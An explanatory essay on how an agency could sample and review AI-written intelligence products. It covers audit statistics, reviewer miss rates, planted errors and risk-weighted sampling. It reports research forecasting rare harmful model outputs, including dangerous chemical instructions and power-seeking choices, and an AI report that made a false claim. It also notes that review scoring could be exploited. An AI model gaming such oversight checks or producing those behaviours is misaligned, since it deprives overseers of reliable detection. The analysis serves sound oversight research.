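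The Justice Department's inspector general tested whether this worked. Auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 applications from more than 700 submitted over five years (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*). The FBI could not produce the original files for four of them. The auditors examined the other 25 and found apparent errors or inadequately supported facts in every one. These applications averaged about 20 issues each, with about 65 in the worst and fewer than five in the best.

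A reviewer doesn't need 25 files to find a common problem. If half of all files have the problem, a random sample of five has a 97% chance of including at least one of them. Even if only one file in ten has it, a random sample of 29 will include an affected file about 95% of the time.

The auditors chose the 29 applications by judgment, however, so the statistics for random samples do not strictly apply. If the sample had been random, finding 25 bad files out of 25 would mean, with 95% confidence, that at least 89% of all files were bad. A better reason to believe the problem was widespread is that other reviewers had found it too. Horowitz also looked at 34 earlier accuracy reviews by the FBI and the Justice Department, which covered 42 applications from the same offices, only one of which was also among the 29. Those reviews had found about 390 issues in 39 of the 42 applications, even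 though field offices knew in advance which applications would be examined and had time to gather documents.

The sample's rate of missing files did not carry over so well. Four of the 29 files were missing, or 14%, which would suggest nearly 1,000 missing files among 7,000 applications. The FBI later inventoried more than 7,000 applications, and DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) counted at least 183 whose files were missing, destroyed or incomplete, which is under 3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the inventory covered a wider set of applications than the sample did and 183 is a minimum. Still, the gap is a good reason not to project a rate from items chosen by judgment.

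The 2020 memorandum did not cover how much the errors mattered. The Justice Department and the FBI later told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, four of which they considered material. The auditors counted another 209 statements without adequate support in the Woods file, although the FBI eventually found the support elsewhere. According to a news report in the Justice Department's press clippings, officials told the court that many of the 400 or so problems were typos or other small mistakes. The Washington Times (2021) reports that the 209 errors were in 27 of the applications, and that none was deemed to have affected the court's findings of probable cause, the legal basis for surveillance.

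The sample was enough to settle the question about paperwork, but it provided almost no information about bad warrants. The four material errors affect at most four applications, too few to estimate a useful rate. Even if the 29 applications had been chosen at random, finding no errors that would have changed the court's decision would leave an upper bound of about 10%, or around 70 wrongly approved applications among the 700.

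DOJ OIG argued that the FBI should treat every error as potentially serious, because even small ones show flaws in a process the court relies on. That is a reasonable management policy, but a count of typos still can't be used to estimate how much surveillance was wrongful.

### Why a low error rate can hide a high expected harm

Ten serious failures in 100,000 products is a rate of 0.01%. An official could truthfully report that 99.99% of the agency's products are free of serious failure, even though the other ten might cause most of the damage.

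The expected harm from each kind of failure is the number of failures multiplied by the average harm one does. Suppose that 2,000 of the month's products are flawed, including the ten serious failures. Suppose also that an ordinary flaw does one unit of harm, such as wasting an hour of a reader's time, and a serious failure does 1,000 units on average. Most serious failures might do little harm because nobody acts on them, while one in a few hundred leads to a disaster. The 1,990 ordinary flaws then do 1,990 units of harm and the ten serious failures do 10,000, so half a percent of the flawed products cause 83% of the expected harm.

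Under these invented figures, the error rate can be a poor guide to whether the AI is getting safer. If a new version halves the ordinary flaws, the error rate falls from 2% to about 1%, but harm falls by only 8%. If another version doubles only the serious failures, to 20, harm rises by 83%, but the error rate goes from 2% to 2.01%, a change that no feasible sample could detect.

Asking reviewers to score the harm of each flaw they find would not solve the problem. The resulting estimates of total harm would be right on average over many years but badly wrong in nearly every month. In about 95% of months, the sample of 500 would contain only ordinary flaws, around ten of them. Scaling their harm up to all 100,000 products would give an estimate of 2,000 units, when the true figure is about 12,000. In the remaining months, the sample would contain a serious failure and the estimate would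 jump to about 200,000.

The ship report was this kind of failure. A false statement about a cargo does almost no harm in a routine shipping summary, but the same sentence could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers once forces began to act on it. Lillis and Cohen do not report how many accurate AI-assisted reports the military had issued that spring, but even thousands would not make the false one less dangerous.

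### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Reading more products takes a lot of work, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a small test. The best-known attempt is *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic. They wanted to use a small test to predict how a model would behave after release, when it might answer far more queries than anyone could test.

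Their method relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. For each test query, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They can run the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can instead calculate the probability that the model assigns to that text. This calculation can show that a query carries a one-in-a-million risk even if the model has never given the bad answer.

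A few queries carry much more risk than the rest, and a larger set of queries will usually include riskier ones. To predict how much riskier, the researchers convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, gives some reason to expect these points to lie close to a straight line. The researchers fit the line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

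As a simplified example with two points, suppose the agency tests 500 questions. The worst has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a serious failure (10⁻³), and the tenth worst has a one in 100,000 chance (10⁻⁵). Going from the tenth worst to the worst therefore multiplies the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. If the line stays straight, every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again. The worst of 5,000 questions would have an exponent of −1.8, which is a chance of about 1.6%. The worst of 50,000 would have a chance of about 8%, and the worst of 100,000 about 12%. The agency would thus forecast that a month's questions include at least one far more likely to produce a serious failure than any it tested.

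Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of queries that they had held back. The behaviours they tested included giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would gain the model power. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the test contained, and were usually within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The agency would need to forecast from 500 questions to 100,000, a factor of 200, which is within that range.

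The forecast is sensitive to the few most extreme points. If the tenth-worst question in the example had a failure chance of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000, the exponent would shrink more slowly and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 questions would drop from 12% to about 3%. An agency could not tell those two chances apart by having people grade repeated answers, because they would have to grade tens of thousands of answers to a single question.

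Calculating the probability that the AI will write a particular text avoids the grading, but someone has to know in advance which text would be wrong. That is possible for test questions with known answers, such as what cargo was on a ship that inspectors later searched. It is much harder for a new judgment about a foreign government's intentions, which can be wrong in many ways, each with many possible wordings.

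In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would produce a particular next word when the event was too rare to show up in ordinary sampling. Their most accurate method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the word more likely, then corrects for having over-represented them. This requires a target that a computer can recognise instantly, and a computer can't recognise a misleading assessment that way.

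An agency cannot safely assume that the tail, the small share of queries with the highest risk, will have the same shape in a new model as in one it has already measured. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues studied how success rates grow when a model gets many attempts at a problem, or an attacker gets many attempts to break its safeguards. For most models the average success rate followed a regular curve, which they traced to how the chances of success were spread across problems. One version of Meta's Llama 3 departed from the curve under attack because its chances were spread differently.

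The line also continues only if the untested questions come from the same source as the tested ones. An outbreak of war changes what policymakers ask, so a straight line through results on peacetime shipping queries would have little bearing on a suspicious manifest during the war. A forged document can make the AI give the same false answer on every run. The question that depends on it then has a failure chance near 100%, which the results from 500 ordinary questions would not have predicted.

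## Will a reviewer recognise the error in a product that is sampled?

The calculations so far assumed that a reviewer who reads a flawed product recognises the flaw. Often the reviewer has no direct way to do so. An assessment might conclude that a neighbouring army is massing for an exercise rather than an invasion. Whether that is true depends on the other government's secret plans, and perhaps on a decision it has not yet made. By the time anyone at the agency knows, the product may be months old.

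Reviewers therefore judge what they can see, mainly how the product uses its sources and whether its conclusion follows from them. This is an imperfect guide to the truth, because a sloppy assessment can be right by luck and even careful work may rest on a source who lied convincingly. So a reviewer may find that a product breaches the standard without being able to tell whether the breach is serious.

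A survey of cancer researchers suggests that it is hard to judge a result from a written report. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, experts forecast whether the results of five laboratory studies would hold up when other teams repeated them. None of the results held up, but only 39% of the forecasts (excluding those of exactly 50%) put the chance of success below 50%. Because all five failed, the survey is better evidence of the experts' optimism than of their ability to tell good studies from bad ones.

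Intelligence agencies nonetheless assume that good tradecraft leads to accurate judgments. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that influential insiders shaped the profession's norms and that few people tested those norms systematically. They also suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that some current practices could be lowering the quality of analysis.

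### Do reviewers agree with each other?

If two reviewers give the same product very different grades, at least one of them has misjudged its quality. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) ran what they describe as the first empirical tests of the Directive 203 standards. They tested whether different people apply the standards consistently, and whether high grades go to reports that experts consider well reasoned. They left a third question, whether well-reasoned reports are also more accurate, for later work.

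The raters were postgraduate students in London who had experience with marking schemes but not with intelligence. They graded reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of ODNI's rating scale. The researchers kept eight of the scale's standards and dropped the one on consistency with earlier judgments, because the problems had none. They compared the students' ratings with those of members of their own project team, who knew the problems well and served as the experts.

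In the first experiment, 41 students spent about half an hour learning the scale and then graded 27 reports, with three students to each report. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. By convention, a value below 0.4 is poor and one above 0.6 is good. The students' value was 0.29 when every standard counted equally, and about zero when evidence and reasoning counted for more. Their scores also correlated only weakly (0.29) with the experts' ratings.

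In the second experiment, 36 other students first practised for 45 minutes by discussing a sample report in groups of two or three until they agreed on its grades. Each student then graded one of 13 reports alone. With equal weights, agreement and the correlation with the experts both rose to 0.61.

Marcoci and colleagues concluded that even brief training helps a good deal. They may be right, but the study's design makes the improvement look more certain than it is. They chose the 13 reports because raters had disagreed about them most in the first experiment, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat without any training. The students who practised together also graded the same report afterwards, and may have learned each other's habits rather than a common standard. With so few reports, the 95% interval for the 0.61 figure runs from below zero to 0.89. Agreement did not improve on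 sourcing, logic and accuracy, which matter most for finding a serious failure.

The scale's marks for accuracy are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These describe how plainly a report states its judgment, so a report could earn the top mark for a confident statement that later proves false.

In a larger, later study, *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience of marking essays received two hours of training and then graded the same 64 reports over four working days. The reliability of a single rater was 0.37, which is poor. Averaging the scores of three raters raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90, because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. The researchers advised using at least three raters, and expected real intelligence problems to be harder to grade than their invented ones.

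The raters complained about "box-ticking". Some felt the scale rewarded a report for having a feature, such as a heading that separated evidence from assumptions, whether or not the report used it well. This is a particular worry with AI-written products because a language model can easily supply every expected heading and caveat. Raters disagreed so much about the standard on visual material that dropping it improved the reliability of three raters to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of raters.

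Using three readers per product would cut the hypothetical agency's sample from 500 products to about 167. That is probably worthwhile when the grade decides what happens to a particular product, but less obviously so for estimating the average score of all products, because the random quirks of single readers largely cancel out over hundreds of readings. They do not cancel out when reviewers give a yes-or-no verdict on a rare flaw, as the arithmetic below shows.

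### Why people miss rare faults

Even a reviewer who knows what to look for is more likely to miss an error that rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for targets in artificial baggage images. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

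Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were positive. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that readers missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of them in the later session.

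Reviewers may be much worse at spotting very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Serious failures at the hypothetical agency are rarer still, at 0.01%. Each of its seven reviewers, reading about 71 products a month, would come across one about every 12 years.

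Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remained about as good at telling a target from a non-target, but they demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one. They therefore missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms. The average shift in how much evidence they demanded was large, though probably overstated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects. Few comparisons involved targets rarer than 1%.

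Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people on searches with targets in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering thoughts. In some laboratory tasks, people also miss rare targets partly because they get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. A reviewer who has to write a paragraph of comments is unlikely to make that mistake.

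### From images to prose

It is risky to apply the numbers from these searches to intelligence review because the tasks differ. Caruso and colleagues' studies used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, none of which resembles an argued assessment. A gun is either in a suitcase or not, and a screener knows what guns look like. A reviewer looking for a misleading judgment may not know exactly what to look for, and the evidence against that judgment may be in a source that the product only cites.

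There is some evidence that rarity also matters for text. In a simulated office job, people who handled 300 emails were significantly more likely to let an attack through when attacks made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. However, recognising a suspicious email is more like spotting a gun than following an argument about a foreign government's intentions.

Proofreading research suggests that the most important errors in an assessment are also the hardest to see. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes a consistent finding that people catch spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning. A reader can spot a misspelling from a single word but has to connect several words or sentences to notice an error of meaning. This takes attention, and people do it less well in a noisy room.

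Errors may be harder to recognise in fluent AI text. A tired analyst might leave typos and clumsy sentences that put a reviewer on guard, but an AI can present a false claim in clean prose, as apparently happened with the report about the Chinese ship.

None of this measures reviewer sensitivity, the share of flawed products that reviewers catch. The volunteers who reviewed AI-written papers for the FARS project may have caught nearly all the integrity problems or only half. To find out, someone has to know which papers were flawed before the volunteers read them.

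Intelligence reviewers also seldom learn whether they were right, which may weaken the shift towards stricter evidence. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people learned this after each trial. Reviewers may even shift the other way. In experiments where people sort items one at a time without feedback, they tend to widen a category as its members become rarer. Reviewers of an improving AI might likewise mark ever smaller faults as flaws, and the measured error rate could then stay level while the products got better. An agency could check for this by having reviewers regrade some old products, without telling them the products had been graded before, and comparing the new grades with the originals.

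### Correcting the error rate

When few products are flawed, even a low false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the measured error rate. Suppose that 1% of products are flawed, and that reviewers flag 70% of flawed products (their sensitivity) and correctly pass 97% of sound ones (their specificity). In a sample of 500, about five products are flawed, and reviewers flag three or four of them. They also wrongly flag 3% of the 495 sound products, or about 15. In total they flag 3.7% of the sample, nearly four times the true error rate, and only about one flag in five is correct.

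The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978. Let p be the true error rate and a the share of products that reviewers flag. The flags come partly from flawed products and partly from sound ones, so

a = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

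With the figures above, this is (0.0367 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0067 / 0.67, which gives the correct rate of 1%.

The agency has to know its reviewers' specificity very accurately for this to work. If it wrongly assumed 98%, the formula would give an error rate of 2.5%. If it assumed 96%, the result would be negative, which is impossible. A mistake about sensitivity matters less, since assuming 50% instead of 70% gives 1.4%. Even if the agency knew both exactly, sampling error would leave a 95% interval from zero to about 3.5%.

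Removing the false alarms would be simpler. A second reviewer could check the 18 or so flagged products against their sources, which would take about 36 hours at two hours each. To estimate how many flaws the first reviewer missed, the second would also have to check a random selection of the products that the first one passed.

Missed flaws also weaken the results from the last two sections. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious failures they read, the chance of catching at least one of the month's ten falls from 4.9% to about 2.5%, and the average wait for a first catch doubles to about 40 months. If they also recognise only half of the ordinary flaws, finding none in a sample of 500 puts the upper bound on the flaw rate at 1.2% instead of 0.6%, or about 1,200 flawed products a month.

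### Many quick readings or fewer thorough ones

Suppose a budget cut leaves the agency with 200 hours of review a month. Its reviewers could read 500 products for 24 minutes each, without opening the sources, and recognise 30% of the flawed ones. Or they could spend two hours checking each of 100 products against its sources and recognise 90% of the flawed ones. The table assumes that 2% of products are flawed and, for now, that reviewers raise no false alarms.

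| | 500 quick readings | 100 checks against the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed products in the sample, on average | 10 | 2 |
| Flawed products found, on average | 3 | 1.8 |
| Error rate before correction | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Corrected rate if the true sensitivity could be 10 points higher or lower | 1.5% to 3% | 1.8% to 2.25% |
| Chance of catching at least one of ten serious failures | 1.5% | 0.9% |

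The quick readings find more errors, so they are better if the aim is to correct as many products as possible. The thorough checks give a more trustworthy error rate, because the estimate depends much less on a guess about what reviewers missed. The ranges in the table leave out chance variation, which is large for both methods.

False alarms strengthen the case for thorough checks. If quick readers wrongly flagged 3% of sound products, they would raise about 15 false alarms for every three real finds, and they couldn't tell which were real without opening the sources. They would also almost never find some flaws, such as a genuine intercept cited for something it does not show. No correction can recover the rate of such a flaw from a sample in which nobody noticed it.

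To measure quality, then, an agency should prefer fewer, deeper checks, at least until it knows how much its quick readers miss. It could learn this by having other reviewers thoroughly check a random sample of what the quick readers have already read, but planting errors is faster. 100 thorough checks a month would turn up fewer than two flawed products on average, so collecting 50 would take more than two years.

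### Planting known errors

Airports test their screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, usually for between 1% and 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether it had planted a threat. It also records hits and misses, which directly measure each screener's sensitivity. The planted threats are also meant to keep screeners attentive by making targets less rare.

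In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied four years of such records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted threats. They found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication of who performs better. For decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommended a reliability of at least 0.8, which required 214 planted threats per screener on average.

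Buser and colleagues checked the scores against the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more planted images were also more likely to pass the covert tests. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so one who finds 90% of planted images will probably find fewer than 90% of real threats. Some planted images looked artificial, and screeners may have learned to recognise others after seeing them repeatedly.

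An agency could plant known errors in the same way. Its staff would alter sound products, for example by citing the wrong intercept or removing a caveat, and put them among the 500 that reviewers read each month. If 3% of the sample were plants, there would be 15 a month, or 100 in about seven months. If the reviewers caught 70 of those 100, the exact 95% interval for their sensitivity would run from 60% to 79%, which is precise enough for a rough correction to the error rate. Comparing individual reviewers would take far longer, since each would see only about two plants a month and need nearly four years to see 100.

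Reviewers will probably find planted errors more easily than the AI's own mistakes, because staff will tend to plant errors they can think of and describe clearly. The agency could reduce this problem by reusing real errors that it discovered after release. It should also report sensitivity separately for each kind of error, since a reviewer who catches nearly every missing caveat may catch almost no misused sources. To measure specificity, it would have to include products that someone had already checked thoroughly and found sound. It would also need a reliable way to stop planted errors from reaching policymakers.

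Planting errors is less promising as a way to make reviewers more alert. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in the laboratory, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more rare targets. That remedy inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also describes the effect as hard to reduce. At airports, a screener who has just found a planted gun may assume that the rest of the bag is safe, and a reviewer who finds a planted error might similarly stop reading carefully.

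### Reading twice

In double reading, two people review the same product without seeing each other's verdict. If each has a sensitivity of 70% and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of flawed products (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. Double reading also increases false alarms. If each reviewer has a specificity of 97%, at least one of them will flag about 6% of sound products. The agency can also review only half as many products.

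The readers should work separately. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. Independent double reading is common in breast screening, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over independent double reading.

Double reading can also help estimate how many flaws both readers missed, without any planted errors. Suppose that over a year one reader finds 60 real flaws, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The first reader found 40 of the second reader's 50, which suggests a sensitivity of 80%. If the first reader's 60 are 80% of the total, there were 75 flaws in the sample. Together the readers found 70, so they probably missed about five.

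That estimate is probably too low, because two reviewers with the same training tend to overlook the same things. If neither opens the sources, both will miss a misused intercept, and their agreement may make the agency more confident in the product. Double reading works best when the second reader does something different, such as starting from the sources and asking what conclusion they support.

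### Scoring forecasts later

All these methods improve the judgment of reviewers who don't know the truth. For forecasts, an agency can eventually compare the product with what happened. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, did this for the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Between 2005 and 2011, its analysts attached numerical probabilities to forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Two outside experts later coded whether the events had occurred.

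Of the 1,514 forecasts the researchers scored, 94% were on the right side of 50%. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time. The researchers also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The analysts averaged 0.074, far better than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

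Their main fault was excessive caution. Events they called likely happened even more often than their probabilities implied. A reviewer reading one report at a time could hardly have noticed this, but it was clear from hundreds of forecasts together. The researchers showed that moving the probabilities further from 50% would have removed most of the error.

But the method covers only part of what analysts write. A quarter of the 3,881 judgments in the reports were explanations, such as why a government had acted as it did, which no later event would clearly confirm. Another 15% were conditional forecasts, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". Some of the remaining forecasts used words like "might" that nobody could convert into a number, and about a fifth of those with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. Mandel and Barnes scored 39% of the judgments. They tested whether leaving out the vague and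 ambiguous forecasts had inflated the analysts' scores, and found that the average score remained good.

A good average is also a poor guide to the worst failures. The 6% of forecasts on the wrong side of 50% might have concerned minor appointments or the outbreak of a war. A single forecast is hard to call wrong, because an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The Canadian results can't serve as an estimate for an AI, because they came from experienced analysts whose managers reviewed their work.

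MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, recorded several other objections from analysts. One is that a forecast may have been accurate even if the event did not occur, for example because officials received a good warning of an attack and prevented it. Some analysts also regard accurate forecasts as less important than helping policymakers understand a situation and their options.

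These objections show that forecast scores should not be an agency's only measure, but they hardly justify having no scores. Yet Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations do not systematically track their accuracy. One reason, according to an article in Policy Options, is the time it takes to keep careful records of what happened.

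That work might be more worthwhile for an agency whose AI writes 100,000 products a month. Many of those products would contain forecasts about the same events, so establishing one outcome could be enough to score hundreds of forecasts. The agency would have to require the AI to give a probability and a date for each forecast when it writes the product, because nobody can reliably add them afterwards. The scores would arrive too late to stop a harmful product, but they would be the only evidence here that depends on events rather than on a reviewer's opinion of the argument.

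## Is it better to choose products by risk than at random?

The hypothetical agency could use most of its 500 readings on the products that could do the most damage, instead of giving every product the same chance of review. Whether this catches more serious failures depends on how well the agency can identify those products in advance.

### Sampling groups at different rates

In stratified sampling, the agency divides its products into strata and draws a random sample from each at a rate set for that stratum. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 100,000 products are high-stakes, for example because they could trigger military action, and the rest are routine. A simple random sample of 500 would include only about ten high-stakes products, so the agency instead reads 400 high-stakes products and 100 routine ones.

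If eight of the ten serious failures are in the high-stakes group, where each product has a one in five chance of being read, the chance of missing all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The agency therefore has about an 83% chance of catching at least one. The table compares this with a simple random sample and an even split, again assuming that reviewers recognise every failure they read.

| | 500 at random | 250 high-stakes, 250 routine | 400 high-stakes, 100 routine |
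|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability if eight failures are high-stakes and two routine | 4.9% | 66% | 83% |
| Detection probability if failures are spread evenly over all products | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Detection probability if all ten are routine | 4.9% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| Upper bound on the routine group's error rate if none of its sampled products is flawed | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

If failures are equally common in both groups, the agency is as likely to detect one by choosing products by risk as by choosing at random. It is less likely to do so only if failures are more common among the products it thought were safe. Even then, its chance of detection falls from poor to very poor, while a grouping that does predict failures could raise that chance a lot.

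Choosing by risk leaves reviewers knowing less about routine products. About 2,900 of them a month could be flawed even if reviewers find no errors in 100 readings. Most serious failures would still go out, because the 400 readings would include, on average, only 1.6 of the eight high-stakes ones. If reviewers recognise only half of the serious failures they read, the 83% chance of catching at least one falls to about 57%.

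### How many readings for each group?

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of readings among strata so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. The rule makes each stratum's share of the sample proportional to N × S, where N is the number of products in the stratum and S is the standard deviation of whatever the agency is measuring there. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a product is flawed, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the stratum's error rate. The agency has to guess p, perhaps from last month's sample.

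If 5% of high-stakes products and 2% of routine ones are flawed, S is 0.218 for the high-stakes group and 0.14 for the routine one, so N × S is 436 and 13,720. Neyman's rule then gives the high-stakes group 15 of the 500 readings. It gets so few because it contains only 2% of the products and so hardly affects the overall error rate.

The agency could instead apply the rule to harm. If a serious failure does 1,000 units of harm, as in the earlier example, and eight of the ten serious failures are in the high-stakes group, that group should get about 111 readings. An agency that only wanted to catch a serious failure would spend all 500 readings on the high-stakes group. It would have a 90% chance of catching at least one, but would learn nothing about the other 98,000 products. So the best number of high-stakes readings is 15, 111 or 500, depending on what the agency wants to know. The 400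 in the example suit an agency that mainly wants to catch failures.

### Sampling by the dollar

Auditors often don't divide items into sharp groups. In monetary-unit sampling, they sample individual dollars in an account rather than invoices. Suppose an account totals $1,000,000 and the auditor wants 50 selections. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first $20,000, selects every 20,000th dollar from there, and fully checks each invoice that contains a selected dollar. An invoice for $2,000 has a 10% chance of selection, and one for $20,000 or more is certain to be chosen.

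If the auditor finds that a $2,000 invoice should have been $1,500, a quarter of its recorded value was wrong. The selected dollar represents $20,000 of the account, so the auditor projects an overstatement of a quarter of that amount, or $5,000.

An agency could give each product points for possible harm and select products at random, with chances proportional to their points. If each high-stakes product had 196 points and each routine one had 1, 500 selections would on average produce the split in the example, 400 high-stakes products and 100 routine ones. With a finer scale, the agency would not have to decide whether a product just below the high-stakes line deserves almost no attention.

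Monetary-unit sampling is weak at finding amounts that are too low. An invoice recorded at a tenth of its true value is only a tenth as likely to be selected as it should be. Sampling by risk would likewise select a dangerous product too rarely if its risk score was too low, as might happen with a shipping summary that nobody expected to lead to forces being sent towards a ship.

### Scoring possible harm

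For sampling, the natural equivalent of an invoice's size is a product's expected harm, the chance that it contains a serious failure multiplied by the damage the failure would do. Before releasing a product, an agency could record four features that bear on its expected harm.

The damage from an error depends on who receives the product and what action it could trigger. An error in a briefing for the president may matter more than the same error in a background paper, and a report that identifies a target can lead to deaths within hours. Neither the recipients nor the resulting actions are fully known at release, because readers forward products and use them for purposes nobody planned.

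A thinly sourced judgment, such as one that rests on a single intercept, is easier to get wrong than one with three independent sources. Counting citations would not be enough to identify thin sourcing, since three reports may all repeat one informant.

A departure from earlier judgments may also be a sign of error, though it may instead reflect a change in events. An agency that checks only new conclusions will miss an old mistake every time the AI repeats it.

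Suppose a presidential briefing has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious failure that would do 5,000 units of harm, and a thinly sourced background paper has a one in 1,000 chance of a failure that would do ten units. The expected harm is 0.5 units for the briefing and 0.01 for the paper, so the briefing should be 50 times as likely to be reviewed, even though the paper is ten times as likely to fail. In practice the agency would have to guess these numbers, and anyone who learned the scoring rules could try to exploit them.

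### Getting back to an overall rate

When products have different chances of selection, the agency can't treat the error rate in its sample as the error rate for all products. Suppose reviewers find flaws in 20 of the 400 high-stakes products and two of the 100 routine ones. The sample's error rate is 22 out of 500, or 4.4%, but this overstates the overall rate because most of the sample came from a small group with an unusually high error rate.

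The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Each flawed product counts as 1/π products, where π is its probability of selection. A high-stakes product had a one in five chance, so it counts as five. A routine one had a one in 980 chance, so it counts as 980. The estimated total is

20 × 5 + 2 × 980 = 2,060 flawed products,

or about 2.1% of the 100,000.

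This estimate is right on average but much less precise than one from a simple random sample, because nearly all of it comes from two flawed products among the 100 routine ones read. A third flawed routine product would have raised the estimate by almost a percentage point. With so few flaws found, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 7%.

Weighting cannot correct for products that have no chance of selection, because nobody reads any of them. An agency that reviewed only its highest-scoring products could find many flaws and still not know whether its low-scoring products were any better. If it then used those flaws to improve the score, the score would get better at detecting the kinds of flaw it already detected.

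To test the score, the agency has to read some low-scoring products, chosen at random. One month of the figures above would not be enough, because error rates of 5% and 2% in samples of this size could easily differ by chance. If the rates stayed the same for a year, the difference would be clear, but it would show only that the score predicts ordinary flaws. If all ten serious failures each month were in the routine group, an agency reading 100 routine products a month would take about eight years on average to catch one.

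### Tax returns and cervical smears

The US Internal Revenue Service has long used both kinds of selection. It scores individual tax returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed, and uses the scores to help choose which to audit. It also audits a random sample of returns for research, and uses the results to update the scoring formula and estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

Random audits are unpopular because they burden many people who have done nothing wrong. After auditing returns from 1988, the IRS dropped plans for its next round under pressure from Congress. It resumed random audits with about 46,000 returns from 2001. Until then, its formula for choosing which returns to audit relied on how people had misreported their taxes in 1988.

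The random audits also let researchers test how returns are chosen. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it did not consider race when choosing returns. They then used random audits to simulate other ways of choosing. Selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise audits that found nothing tended to.

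The choice of what a score should predict therefore matters as much as how well it predicts. If an intelligence agency judged its score by the share of reviews that found a flaw, its reviewers might end up reading products with missing caveats, which are common and easy to spot, instead of products with a small chance of starting a war.

An agency may not lose much by keeping some randomness in how it chooses products. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used IRS data to test ways of selecting tax returns that favoured those with high predicted underpayment but kept the selection probabilities known. Their method gave an unbiased estimate of total unpaid tax and found about as much unpaid tax as methods designed only to find it.

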